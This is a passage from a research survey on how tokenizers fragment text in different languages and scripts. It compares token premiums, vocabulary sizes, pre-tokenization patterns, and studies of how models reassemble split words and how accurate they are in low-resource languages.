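Different models can share a tokenizer. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) examined 33 released tokenizers and found 24 distinct ones. Phi-4, OLMo 2 and Granite 4.1, for example, split every test sentence exactly as GPT-4's 2023 tokenizer does. The Nepali premium was 1.83 for Llama 4's tokenizer and 4.42 for Qwen3's.

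The choice of text matters too. Petrov and colleagues and Câmara both tested GPT-4's 2023 tokenizer, so their results show what happens when only the corpus changes:

| Language | FLORES-200 | Universal Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Hausa | 2.00 | 2.96 |
| Vietnamese | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| Yoruba | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Arabic | 3.04 | 2.72 |
| Hindi | 4.79 | 5.41 |
| Tamil | 7.65 | 9.55 |
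| Amharic | 7.68 | 9.99 |

Tamil and Amharic are far above Spanish in both columns, but Vietnamese moves from below Arabic to well above it. Legal vocabulary may explain some of the changes. Unicode may also contribute, at least for Vietnamese and Yoruba, because it has two ways to store many accented letters, and the longer way usually takes more tokens. A modest difference in premium between two languages means little unless it appears in more than one corpus.

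*The African Language Tax* (2026) repeats its FLORES measurements on SIB-200 to check that the results are not an artifact of one corpus. This check is weak because SIB-200 is itself built from FLORES, so the two are almost guaranteed to agree. The paper also includes a collection of news translations, which is a better test.

### What predicts a high premium

Mehta and colleagues found that script predicted fragmentation in Qwen3's tokenizer better than resource level did. Odia needed about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese but not Māori, yet its tokenizer fragmented both far more than Māori. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* plotted premiums against numbers of speakers and found a similar divide among languages with fewer speakers, with low premiums for those in Latin script and steep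 ones for those in other scripts.

Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili are Indian languages that use Devanagari, like Hindi, but have far less text online. In Petrov and colleagues' full results, their premiums in GPT-4's 2023 tokenizer are 4.69, 4.70 and 4.90, against 4.79 for Hindi. If the amount of text online determined the premium, theirs should be much higher than Hindi's. They share many words with Hindi, which may lower their premiums, but the tokenizer's vocabulary contains so little Devanagari that few of those words have their own token.

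The amount of text available in a language matters more once a vocabulary covers its script. The tokenizer of XLM-R, a model Facebook trained on about 100 languages, covers Asian scripts much better. Its premium is 1.25 for Hindi, 1.47 for Bhojpuri and 1.58 for Maithili. The gap is much wider between Burmese (1.72) and Shan (4.43), which use the same script, though Shan has some letters of its own.

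Comparing Hindi with Bhojpuri is a better test of whether fragmentation weakens safety than comparing Hindi with Khmer. A tokenizer like GPT-4's fragments Hindi and Bhojpuri about equally, but Hindi has far more training data. If a model refused harmful requests much less often in Bhojpuri than in Hindi, fragmentation could not be the main reason.

Ahia and colleagues tried to remove the effect of data by training byte-level BPE tokenizers on parallel text, with one language per script and vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. The token counts still differed at every vocabulary size, which led them to conclude that properties of the language and script must play a part. Some of the difference could come from the pre-tokenization rule, which the experiment didn't vary.

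### One language in two scripts

Comparing different languages always leaves some doubt about whether grammar or word length explains the result. FLORES has a few languages in two scripts, which removes most of that doubt. The clearest case is Tamasheq, which FLORES includes in Latin letters and in Tifinagh:

| Relative to English | Latin letters | Tifinagh |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.95 | 0.94 |
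| UTF-8 bytes | 1.01 | 2.29 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 2.39 | 10.43 |
| GPT-4 tokens (2023) | 2.22 | 10.13 |

The Tifinagh version has almost the same number of characters as the Latin one but takes 4.4 times as many GPT-2 tokens. Longer byte codes account for a factor of about 2.3, because each Tifinagh letter takes three bytes. The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from the vocabulary, which has many merges for Latin letters and hardly any for Tifinagh.

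This comparison holds the language fixed, but not the amount of training data in each script. Latin-script Tamasheq needs fewer tokens because it reuses fragments that the tokenizer learned from English and French, and a model will also have seen those fragments far more often. If a model were safer in Latin-script Tamasheq, the reason could be the lower token count or the model's greater familiarity with the letters.

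Arabic shows that Latin letters have no built-in advantage. In GPT-2's tokenizer, Standard Arabic has a premium of 4.40 in its own script and 2.51 in Latin letters. In XLM-R's tokenizer, which was trained on plenty of Arabic, the premium is lower in Arabic script (1.18) than in Latin letters (1.94).

### Latin-script exceptions

Yoruba has the highest GPT-4o premium in Roy and colleagues' test, above Bengali and Tamil, even though it uses the Latin alphabet. They attribute this to its tone marks and dotted letters, which tokenizer vocabularies may cover poorly. Their Yoruba text was a machine translation that no fluent speaker had validated, so the result would be weak by itself, but Câmara's figure of 3.14, from a published translation of the Declaration, supports it.

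Several other African languages that add letters such as ɛ and ɔ to the Latin alphabet also have high token premiums. In GPT-4's 2023 tokenizer, Petrov and colleagues measured premiums of 3.67 for Fon, 4.00 for Nuer and 4.74 for Kabiyè, all higher than the 3.04 for Arabic. Zulu, which uses only the basic letters, has a premium of 2.20. Zulu would therefore be a better choice than Yoruba, which is somewhat fragmented, as the unfragmented low-resource language in a comparison with Khmer.

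### Weaknesses of the measures

Researchers use four main measures of fragmentation, and they can disagree about which language is worst off.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | tokens ÷ words | Depends on what counts as a word |
| Tokenization premium | tokens ÷ tokens in the English translation | Mixes text length with fineness of splitting |
| Characters per token | characters ÷ tokens | Characters carry different amounts of information |
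| Single-token retention | words kept whole ÷ words in a list | Treats two tokens and ten tokens alike |

In Thai, Khmer and Burmese, which lack spaces between words, fertility depends on the program that counts the words. A program that splits text only at spaces treats a whole Thai clause as a single "word" with dozens of tokens. A word-splitting program gives a more sensible count, but the count may differ between programs, and many languages have no such program. Ahia and colleagues avoided fertility partly for this reason. The amount of meaning per word also varies between languages. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) notes that a Chinese word usually has close to one meaningful part, while a Malayalam word can combine several. Some of Malayalam's high fertility therefore reflects longer words.

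*Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2025) proposed supplementing fertility with single-token retention, the percentage of words that a tokenizer keeps whole. The paper measured retention on 1,000 common English words and their translations into six other languages. Chinese had the highest fertility on news text, at 1.82 to 2.40 tokens per word against 1.22 to 1.27 for English. But many common Chinese words were kept whole, and Hindi had the lowest retention in all six tokenizers. Retention is easy to interpret, but it doesn't distinguish mild from severe fragmentation. The Amharic greeting ሰላም would score zero whether it took three tokens or nine.

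Characters per token does distinguish those cases, with values of 1 and 0.33. It is less useful for comparing scripts, because a Chinese character conveys about as much as three English letters. One character per token is therefore reasonably efficient for Chinese but very inefficient for English.

The premium avoids both problems by comparing whole texts with the same meaning, but it depends on the translation. Câmara compared two Portuguese translations of the Declaration and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 from the same tokenizer. Parity with English, a premium of 1, isn't a natural target either. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* calculates that Nepali would have a premium of only 0.77 to 0.80 if every Nepali chunk were a single token, so a premium of 1 would still involve some splitting. *Removable and Irreducible* (2026) tries to separate avoidable tokens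 from those due to the content. It estimates the amount of content by compressing the text as a sequence of visible characters, so that scripts with three-byte code points don't appear to contain more information.

Measures based on token counts fail when a tokenizer discards text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* reports that Google's T5 needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and suggests that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. The paper's own counts contradict this, because they show only ten three-byte characters in T5's vocabulary and nearly all Chinese characters are three bytes long. The tokenizer must be replacing most of the text with unknown tokens. The ratio of 0.49 for Shan in multilingual BERT looks like the same error, and both values lower the averages in the paper's plot of token premiums against number of speakers.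 Petrov and colleagues excluded any language in which more than 10% of characters became unknown, which removed 42% of the languages for FlanT5, a descendant of T5.

### Cost, speed and context

For short texts, the extra cost can be small. Roy and colleagues estimated that, at GPT-4o's May 2026 price, 1,000 short tutoring questions would cost $0.07 more in Bengali than in English, and $0.18 more in Yoruba. The extra cost is larger for longer tasks. Ahia and colleagues found that summarizing news articles with ChatGPT cost up to four times as much in Telugu and Amharic as in English.

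Extra tokens also add processing time, though not in proportion to their number. Petrov and colleagues found that RoBERTa, an older model with nearly the same token counts as GPT-2, took almost twice as long to process Shan as English, despite the 19-fold difference in tokens. Generating text should slow down more, since chatbots produce replies one token at a time.

The limit on how much text a model can process at once, its context window, is harder to avoid. GPT-4o's window holds 128,000 tokens, but the Bengali text that fills it would take only about 82,000 tokens in English, and the Yoruba text only 54,000. ChatGPT's window in 2023 was 4,096 tokens, which left no room for even one worked example with most of the Telugu and Amharic articles in Ahia and colleagues' test. Petrov and colleagues point out that automated content moderation faces the same limit: with the tokenizers of that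 time, a moderation model could read less than a tenth as much Burmese as English in one pass.

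## How has script coverage changed from GPT-2 to the models of 2026?

OpenAI has doubled the size of its vocabulary twice since GPT-2. That model's tokenizer had 50,257 entries in 2019. GPT-4's, which OpenAI calls cl100k, had 100,277, and o200k, which came with GPT-4o in 2024, has 200,019. Regmi and colleagues ran the same FLORES-200 sentences through all three:

| Tokenizer | Entries | Tokens per Nepali word | Bytes per Nepali token | Tokens per English word |
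|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 10.97 | 1.66 | 1.28 |
| cl100k | 100,277 | 6.98 | 2.61 | 1.24 |
| o200k | 200,019 | 2.32 | 7.84 | 1.23 |

A Devanagari character takes three bytes, so the average Nepali token held about half a character in GPT-2, slightly less than one in cl100k and about two and a half in o200k. cl100k still lacked single tokens for some basic letters. In an example from Firestone and colleagues, it split अ, the first letter of the Devanagari alphabet, into two tokens that mean nothing separately. The average English token hardly changed in length, because English had little room to improve.

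The step to o200k was the larger one partly because OpenAI both enlarged the vocabulary and changed the splitting pattern to keep vowel signs inside words. Llama 3 gives a rough idea of what the vocabulary alone could have done. It uses cl100k's splitting pattern with about 28,000 more vocabulary entries, and it needs 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, compared with 6.98 for cl100k and 2.32 for o200k. So a better vocabulary could have delivered at least two thirds of the improvement under the old pattern.

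Comparing how reliably GPT-4 and GPT-4o refuse harmful requests in Nepali wouldn't isolate the tokenizer's effect on safety, because OpenAI changed the model and its training along with the tokenizer.

### Why size alone doesn't decide coverage

Other developers have enlarged their vocabularies too. Meta went from 32,000 entries in Llama 2 to 128,256 in Llama 3 and about 200,000 in Llama 4. Mistral went from about 33,000 to 131,072 with Tekken. The results for Nepali don't follow the sizes:

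| Tokenizer | Entries | How it splits words | Tokens per Nepali word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkios | 65,536 | Letters and marks | 1.69 |
| Sarvam-1 | 68,096 | Not by letter | 2.66 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | Letters only | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | Letters and marks | 4.29 |
| Tekken | 131,072 | Letters and marks | 3.17 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | Letters only | 6.57 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | Not by letter | 1.72 |
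| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | Not by letter | 3.13 |

Regmi and colleagues built the Arkios tokenizer for English and Nepali, and Sarvam-1's tokenizer is for Indian languages. Both have far smaller vocabularies than Gemma 2's but tokenize Nepali better, because fewer languages share each vocabulary.

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are the most useful pair to compare, because their vocabularies differ by only 559 entries. DeepSeek-V3 has the better pattern but needs more tokens, because its tokenizer's training text contained little Devanagari. Qwen2.5 has over 20,000 more entries than either, yet needs almost as many tokens as cl100k. Its letters-only pattern can't be the whole reason, since Llama 3 has the same pattern and needs fewer tokens. Most of Qwen2.5's extra entries must be for other text.

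The same tokenizers also differ on Ukrainian, which the pattern doesn't affect because Ukrainian writes its vowels as letters. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, counted tokens in 12 Ukrainian legal terms. Llama 3.3 averaged 3.6 tokens per term, DeepSeek 5.4 and Qwen3 6.6. The word for "entrepreneurship" took three, eight and nine tokens respectively. Greek text took 5.73 tokens per word with Qwen3 and 2.29 with Llama 4. Ovcharov argues that Qwen and DeepSeek have few vocabulary entries for Ukrainian word parts because they were trained mainly on English and Chinese.

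That explanation is an inference from released tokenizers, whose training text is mostly secret. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, tested it directly by training tokenizers on English and French parliamentary text, varying the share of French while keeping the vocabulary at 50,000 entries and the amount of text constant. The French premium was about 1.82 with no French and 1.17 with 25% French, and adding more French brought little further benefit. Coverage therefore changed greatly with no change in vocabulary size, but because French shares an alphabet with English, the experiment doesn't show how much text a new script would need.

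Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, compared 24 tokenizers from 2019 to 2025 on Wikipedia articles. The figures below are tokens per character relative to English:

| Tokenizer | Entries | Hindi | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,256 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
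| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Llama 2 does better than GPT-2 on all three languages despite having a smaller vocabulary. BLOOM is the best of the six on Hindi but second worst on Thai, where it does slightly worse than Llama 2 even though BLOOM's vocabulary is almost eight times as large.

These figures are more reliable for comparing tokenizers on one language than for comparing languages. The articles aren't translations of one another, and some probably differ in length. Chiu's GPT-2 figure for Russian, 14.9, would be impossible for texts of equal length, because a Russian letter is two bytes and so takes at most two tokens.

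### What a larger vocabulary costs

Every entry needs its own embedding. The length of an embedding is the model's width, so the size of the full table is

parameters = entries × width.

At a width of 4,096, the embedding table would need about 206 million parameters for GPT-2's vocabulary and about 819 million for o200k's. Many models also have a second table of the same size for choosing the next token, which doubles these counts. Reading a token takes little computation because the model only looks up one row, but generating one requires scoring every entry in the vocabulary, which takes about 819 million multiplications for o200k at this width.

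Vocabulary embeddings take up a larger share of a small model's parameters. The language models that Regmi and colleagues trained have 268 million parameters, a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, so one embedding table accounts for 67 million parameters, a quarter of the total. Using o200k's vocabulary instead would increase the table to 205 million parameters and make the whole model about 50% larger.

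Larger vocabularies help some languages much more than others. Between cl100k and o200k, the number of tokens per English word fell by less than 1%, while the number needed for Nepali text fell to a third of what it was. A developer whose users mostly write English therefore has little reason to adopt the larger vocabulary. Adding entries for rare scripts also risks creating more under-trained tokens.

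### The pattern that most open models still use

The fix for split vowel signs has been public since GPT-4o and doesn't require a larger vocabulary. To find out how many models have adopted it, Regmi and colleagues examined the 2,000 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and the 2,000 most downloaded for text generation, a total of 3,479 distinct repositories. A program read each repository's tokenizer settings and classified the splitting pattern.

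The letters-only pattern is used by 63.3% of the 1,345 text-generation repositories that the researchers could classify. Many repositories are modified copies of the same few models, which could inflate that share, so the researchers also counted each distinct tokenizer once and found the pattern in 52.9% of 412 tokenizers. Weighted by downloads in the previous 30 days, the share was 72.5%. It was lower across the overall list, which also includes models for search and other tasks, at 45.2% of repositories and 30.3% of downloads.

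Few developers seem to have chosen this pattern deliberately. Hugging Face's byte-level tokenizer software applies GPT-2's pattern by default, and tokenizer files often don't mention the setting. Qwen's new pattern will also take time to spread. In the census, 510 repositories had Qwen3's letters-only pattern, and 108 had the newer one from Qwen3.5.

The census measures how common the pattern is, not how many people it affects. The pattern does not harm a model that handles only English. Only 78 of the classified text-generation repositories carried a tag for an affected language, and 67.9% of those used the pattern, though developers fill in such tags unevenly. The census also leaves out repositories that require permission to download. According to Serval, these include Meta's copy of Llama 3.1, which is letters-only, and Google's copy of Gemma 3, so the omission doesn't clearly bias the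 result in one direction.

The finding matters for safety research because studying a model's internal activations requires an open model. A researcher who picks a popular one will probably get a tokenizer that splits Hindi or Khmer at every or nearly every vowel sign. Results from that model may not carry over to models with newer tokenizers.

### Scripts that newer tokenizers still miss

Serval measured premiums for six public tokenizers on NTREX-128, a collection of professionally translated news. The median language had a premium between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. These are three of the individual results:

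| Tokenizer | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| o200k | 1.43 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Llama 3 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Tekken | 1.30 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

Arabic now has a low token premium in every model. The premium for Hindi varies widely between models, and the premium for Khmer varies even more. Tekken has the lowest premium for Arabic and by far the highest for Khmer, so it would be misleading to call it simply a good or bad multilingual tokenizer.

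The Khmer figure suggests that Tekken has almost no Khmer tokens. Khmer text in FLORES is 3.33 times as long in bytes as its English equivalent, and Tekken's English tokens average 4.78 bytes. A premium of 14.32 then implies

3.33 × 4.78 ÷ 14.32 ≈ 1.1 bytes per Khmer token,

or nearly one token per byte. The same calculation gives about 5 bytes for o200k, which is more than one and a half characters. Both estimates are rough because they combine two collections of text.

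Tibetan, Lao and Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, have similar problems, with premiums of 10 to 14 on the least suitable tokenizers. In Câmara's measurements, OpenAI's move from cl100k to o200k cut the Hindi premium by 72% but the Amharic premium by only 32%. The old pattern already kept runs of Ethiopic letters together, so Amharic could gain only from new vocabulary entries, and OpenAI evidently added few.

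A newer model doesn't necessarily have a newer tokenizer. DeepSeek V3 and V4 gave identical token counts on all of Serval's texts, and so did the Tekken files of old and current Mistral models. Published lists can also be wrong about which tokenizer a model uses. Ovcharov lists Mistral Large 3 with a vocabulary of 32,000, but Serval checked the official files and found it uses Tekken.

### What is known about GPT, Gemini and Claude

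OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in the tiktoken software library. Serval lists o200k as the tokenizer of both GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family, and docs.rs' *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, the documentation of an outside library built on tiktoken, lists models up to GPT-5.4. Neither source shows which tokenizer GPT-6 uses. Serval reports that Google's open Gemma 3 has the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, so anyone can examine Gemini 2.0's tokenizer. Assuming that Gemini 3 or 4 also uses it would be a guess.

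Claude's tokenizer isn't public. Anthropic introduced the current one with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to the launch announcement, it improves how the model processes text but produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, thought this was the first time a new Claude model had changed the tokenizer. Anthropic's *Token counting* states that the Fable and Mythos models from 5 to 5.2 share it, and that counts are roughly 30% higher than on models before Opus 4.7. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Pricing*, which lists the definition of a text-editing tool at 974 tokens on the newer models and 745 on the older ones, an increase of 31%.

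The increase seems to fall mainly on English and code. The blog post *opus 4.7* (2026) compared the old and new tokenizers in 53 languages. English prose took 31% more tokens with the new one, while Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean took the same number, and no language took fewer. The post suggests that Anthropic removed long English tokens from the vocabulary, perhaps to make room for images or to shrink the model, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

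This can mislead anyone who tracks fairness by the tokenization premium. If Hindi takes as many tokens as before and English takes 31% more, the Hindi premium falls by 24%, although nothing has improved for Hindi. Serval's measurements may contain a milder version of the same effect. The French premium is 1.45 with the new Claude tokenizer and about 1.57 with the older one in Haiku 4.5. But the English news text takes about 84,000 tokens on the new Claude models, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 with the other companies' tokenizers.

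Serval obtained these figures by sending 7,991 requests, each containing one sentence, to Anthropic's free token-counting service and subtracting the seven tokens that the service adds to every message. The study covered only French and Chinese on Claude, but the same method would work for Khmer, Amharic or single characters. If the letter ሰ alone counted as three tokens, the tokenizer would almost certainly be encoding it as individual bytes.

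However, a token count can't show where a longer word is split or how large the vocabulary is. Researchers also can't change how a word is split for Claude, as they can with an open model. Doing so would be one of the most direct tests of whether fragmentation affects refusal.

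## Does fragmentation make a model understand less?

If fragmentation weakens refusal, it probably does so by making the model understand less. But models are good at putting split words back together, at least in English, and most of their loss of accuracy in rare languages probably has other causes.

### How a model reassembles a word

A model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B has 32. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. If the tokenizer has split a word, only attention can combine information from its pieces.

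Researchers call this reassembly "detokenization". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the reassembled word at its last token, the first point where the model has read all of it. They took the numbers Llama 2 computed there, inserted them into a new prompt as if they were a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With numbers from the best layers, around the fifth to seventh, the model repeated the word correctly 64% of the time. It never repeated 22.6% of the words correctly, whichever layer the numbers came from. Some of those failures may come from the method, since a model could spread a word's meaning over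 several positions.

The researchers also split common words artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". For 93.2% of these words, the model's internal vector at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the whole word in at least one layer. For misspelled words, the figure was 66%.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) identifies which parts of Llama 2 reassemble words from their pieces. The model reassembles "po" + "or" well but "err" + "or" badly. Busigin and Pinter took the attention output at "or" in the model's second layer and copied it from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across pairs like this, which share their last piece, the copying closed an average of 53% of the gap between failing to reassemble the first word and succeeding. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output did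 almost nothing, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore delivers a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines that signal with the last piece.

They found the same division of labour in twelve models, always within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. It also held for words of up to six tokens. A third token added about three layers to the process, but each further token added less than one.

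Llama 2 handles some splits much better than others. When "advanced" is split into "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts almost the same next words as it does for the unsplit word. When it is split into "advance" + "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. Among the fifth of split words that the model reassembled best, its top prediction matched the one for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth.

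All these experiments used English words. An Amharic word split into nine byte tokens is harder to assemble, and neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Busigin and Pinter tested whether the early layers can also assemble bytes into characters. Moon and colleagues had models complete characters from their first bytes, which measured writing rather than understanding. Some version of the process must work, since models answer questions in heavily fragmented scripts.

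### Accuracy falls as token counts rise

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that translators put into 16 African languages. The models scored 30 percentage points lower in these languages than in English on average. For the ten models whose fertility they could calculate, the researchers fitted a line for each of five subjects, with one point per language:

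accuracy = a + b × fertility.

The slope b is the change in accuracy associated with one more token per word. It was negative in all 50 model-subject pairs, ranging from −0.002 (0.2 percentage points lower accuracy) to −0.185 (18.5 points lower). The slope was statistically significant in 24 pairs, and 12 of these remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

The fact that all 50 lines slope down is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every line uses the same languages. If a few languages have both high fertility and little training text, all 50 lines will slope down together. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate fertility from the availability of training data. Most of the languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu, also use Latin letters, so the results are little evidence about scripts that tokenizers reduce to bytes.

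Their data does include one comparison between models with the same tokenizer. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so both split text the same way, but R1 reasons at length before it answers. The gap between English and the African languages was 34.4 points for V3 and 22.9 for R1, so it shrank by a third with no change in fragmentation.

The association was also weaker in the better models. Ten of the 12 results that remained significant after the correction came from Phi-4, Pixtral 12B, Qwen2.5 32B and Aya 23, which were among the weakest models tested. None came from R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are old, and current ones may be less affected.

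### Bits per byte

Researchers can avoid the confound with training data by training models that differ only in their tokenizer, as Rust and colleagues did, but they then need a score that is fair to every tokenizer. Developers usually score a model by how much probability it gives to each correct next token, but a long token is harder to predict than a short one. Bits per byte (BPB) avoids this by adding up the score over a whole text and dividing by the text's length in bytes:

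BPB = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) ÷ (number of bytes),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. Lower is better.

Suppose one model encodes the nine-byte word ሰላም as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/512. Since 512 is 2⁹, the model's loss on the word is 9 bits, or 1 bit per byte (BPB). Another model encodes the word as nine byte tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Its total loss is also 9 bits, so its BPB is also 1. The loss per token is 9 bits for the first model and 1 bit for the second, although both give the word the same probability.

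BPB is only useful for comparisons within one language. A model can have a BPB of 0.4 in Nepali and 1.15 in English without being better at Nepali, because Devanagari takes three bytes per character and the first two are easy to guess. BPB also measures prediction rather than comprehension, although the two usually improve together.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Regmi and colleagues trained three models of 268 million parameters on Nepali and English. Two used the letters-only splitting pattern, which breaks Nepali words at vowel signs, and one used the repaired pattern:

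| Model | Pattern | Training tokens | Nepali BPB | English BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Letters only | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
| B | Letters and marks | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |
| C | Letters only | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |

Model B needed 4.43% fewer bits per byte than Model A on Nepali. But B's tokens are longer, so it was trained on much more text than A in the same number of tokens. Model C controls for this by keeping the old pattern and training on enough extra tokens to cover as much text as B. The extra tokens increased computation by 59%.

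C closes about 86% of the gap between A and B, so most of B's advantage came from reading more text. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining difference of 0.65% is too small to trust from one training run per model, and they put more weight on its direction. C did better than B on English, which both patterns split into the same chunks, as expected from C's extra computation. But B did better on Nepali, which suggests that fragmentation does some harm of its own, though not much.

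The smaller figure is probably the relevant one for a rare script, because when a language has very little text, a developer can train the model on all of it, often several times, whatever the tokenizer. The full 4.43% would apply to a developer with plenty of Nepali text and a fixed token budget.

In a much larger experiment, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 54 different tokenizers, keeping the 31-language training corpus and the number of training tokens the same. Changing the tokenizer affected BPB more than changing the random seed did in every language. BPB tended to vary more between tokenizers for languages with less training data (a correlation of −0.52). Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made that language's BPB worse in all 31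 cases.

These effects were modest. Training the tokenizer only on English was the most harmful of 25 single changes to its design, and it raised the average BPB by 0.0386, or roughly 3%. Within a language, tokenizers that produced more tokens per word or split more characters also tended to have worse BPB. Part of this pattern again reflects how much text each model read. When the researchers adjusted for that, only about three fifths of the significant correlations between tokenizer properties and BPB in individual languages remained.

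To help the languages with the least data, Meister and colleagues reversed the usual shares in the tokenizer's training text, giving these languages the most, but kept the proportions of the model's own training data. Tamil received the largest share, yet its BPB rose by 0.267, the largest deterioration of any language. The rise was about half as large when no document appeared twice in the model's training. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained too little Tamil for it to learn good embeddings for the new tokens. If they are right, a model can learn a language with scarce data better from many small, familiar tokens than from fewer large ones.

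*TokEval*, by the same lead author and with an overlapping set of models, found something similar in languages the models had not been trained on. In the 31 trained languages, BPB was 0.018 higher for each standard deviation increase in fertility. Across all 215 test languages, 184 of them untrained, tokenizers with higher fertility instead had lower BPB (correlation of −0.57).

According to the paper, the reversal happens because a tokenizer with many multilingual entries cuts a language the model hasn't learned into long tokens from languages it has learned. The model then makes confident predictions that suit the wrong language, and BPB penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Given short byte fragments, the model spreads probability across more possible continuations. The reversal therefore shows only that models predict an unfamiliar language less badly in bytes, not that they understand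 it better.

*TokEval* also tested whether models could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 24 languages. An increase of one standard deviation in character splitting was associated with a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy, and fertility had no significant effect. Neither study trained models on Amharic, Khmer or Burmese. The languages with the least data were Bengali and Tamil.

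### The same questions in two scripts

Some languages have two writing systems in use, so researchers can ask a model identical questions in both. Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues (2025), in *TUMLU*, did this with school exam questions in four Turkic languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Language | Script | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
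| Crimean Tatar | Latin | 80.0 | 61.8 | 49.8 |
| Crimean Tatar | Cyrillic | 66.1 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | 82.7 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
| Kazakh | Latin | 78.0 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Uyghur | Arabic | 70.8 | 56.1 | 42.2 |
| Uyghur | Latin | 64.5 | 53.4 | 36.0 |
| Uzbek | Latin | 68.6 | 50.4 | 36.9 |
| Uzbek | Cyrillic | 67.9 | 51.1 | 39.4 |

The models did better in whichever script has more text online. FineWeb 2, a large collection of web text, has 21 million Crimean Tatar words in Latin letters and 2 million in Cyrillic. For Kazakh, it has 1.8 billion words in Cyrillic and none in Latin. Uzbek is fairly evenly divided, and its results were mixed. Latin letters alone don't explain the pattern, because the models did worse with them in Kazakh and Uyghur. However, Isbarov and colleagues didn't report token counts, so their results don't show how much fragmentation changed with the script.

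Llama 3.1 70B is an exception. It answered 28.48% of the Uyghur questions correctly in Arabic script, barely better than guessing, and 41.30% in Latin letters. Its low Arabic-script score must be at least partly due to something other than fragmentation, because other models with the same tokenizer did better on those questions. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.0%, and the later Llama 3.3 70B scored 45.6%.

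In India, people often type their languages in Latin letters. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on implied meanings, such as polite refusals and sarcasm, in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. On the multiple-choice questions, the models averaged 76.5% in the native scripts and 70.6% in Latin letters. In Malayalam, Qwen3 32B scored 23 points higher in the native script, even though its tokenizer covers Indian scripts poorly and almost certainly used more tokens for that script than for Latin letters. This evidence is limited because the benchmark has only about 45 multiple-choice questions in Malayalam, so 23 points is about ten questions.

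Models usually did better with native script than with Latin letters in Singh and colleagues' test, but there were exceptions. Qwen3 did slightly worse with native script in Punjabi, as did Cohere's Command A in Malayalam. The question isn't settled, because Singh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Latin letters cut the token count of Indian languages two- to fourfold and models did as well as with native script or better.

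### Splitting familiar text in unfamiliar ways

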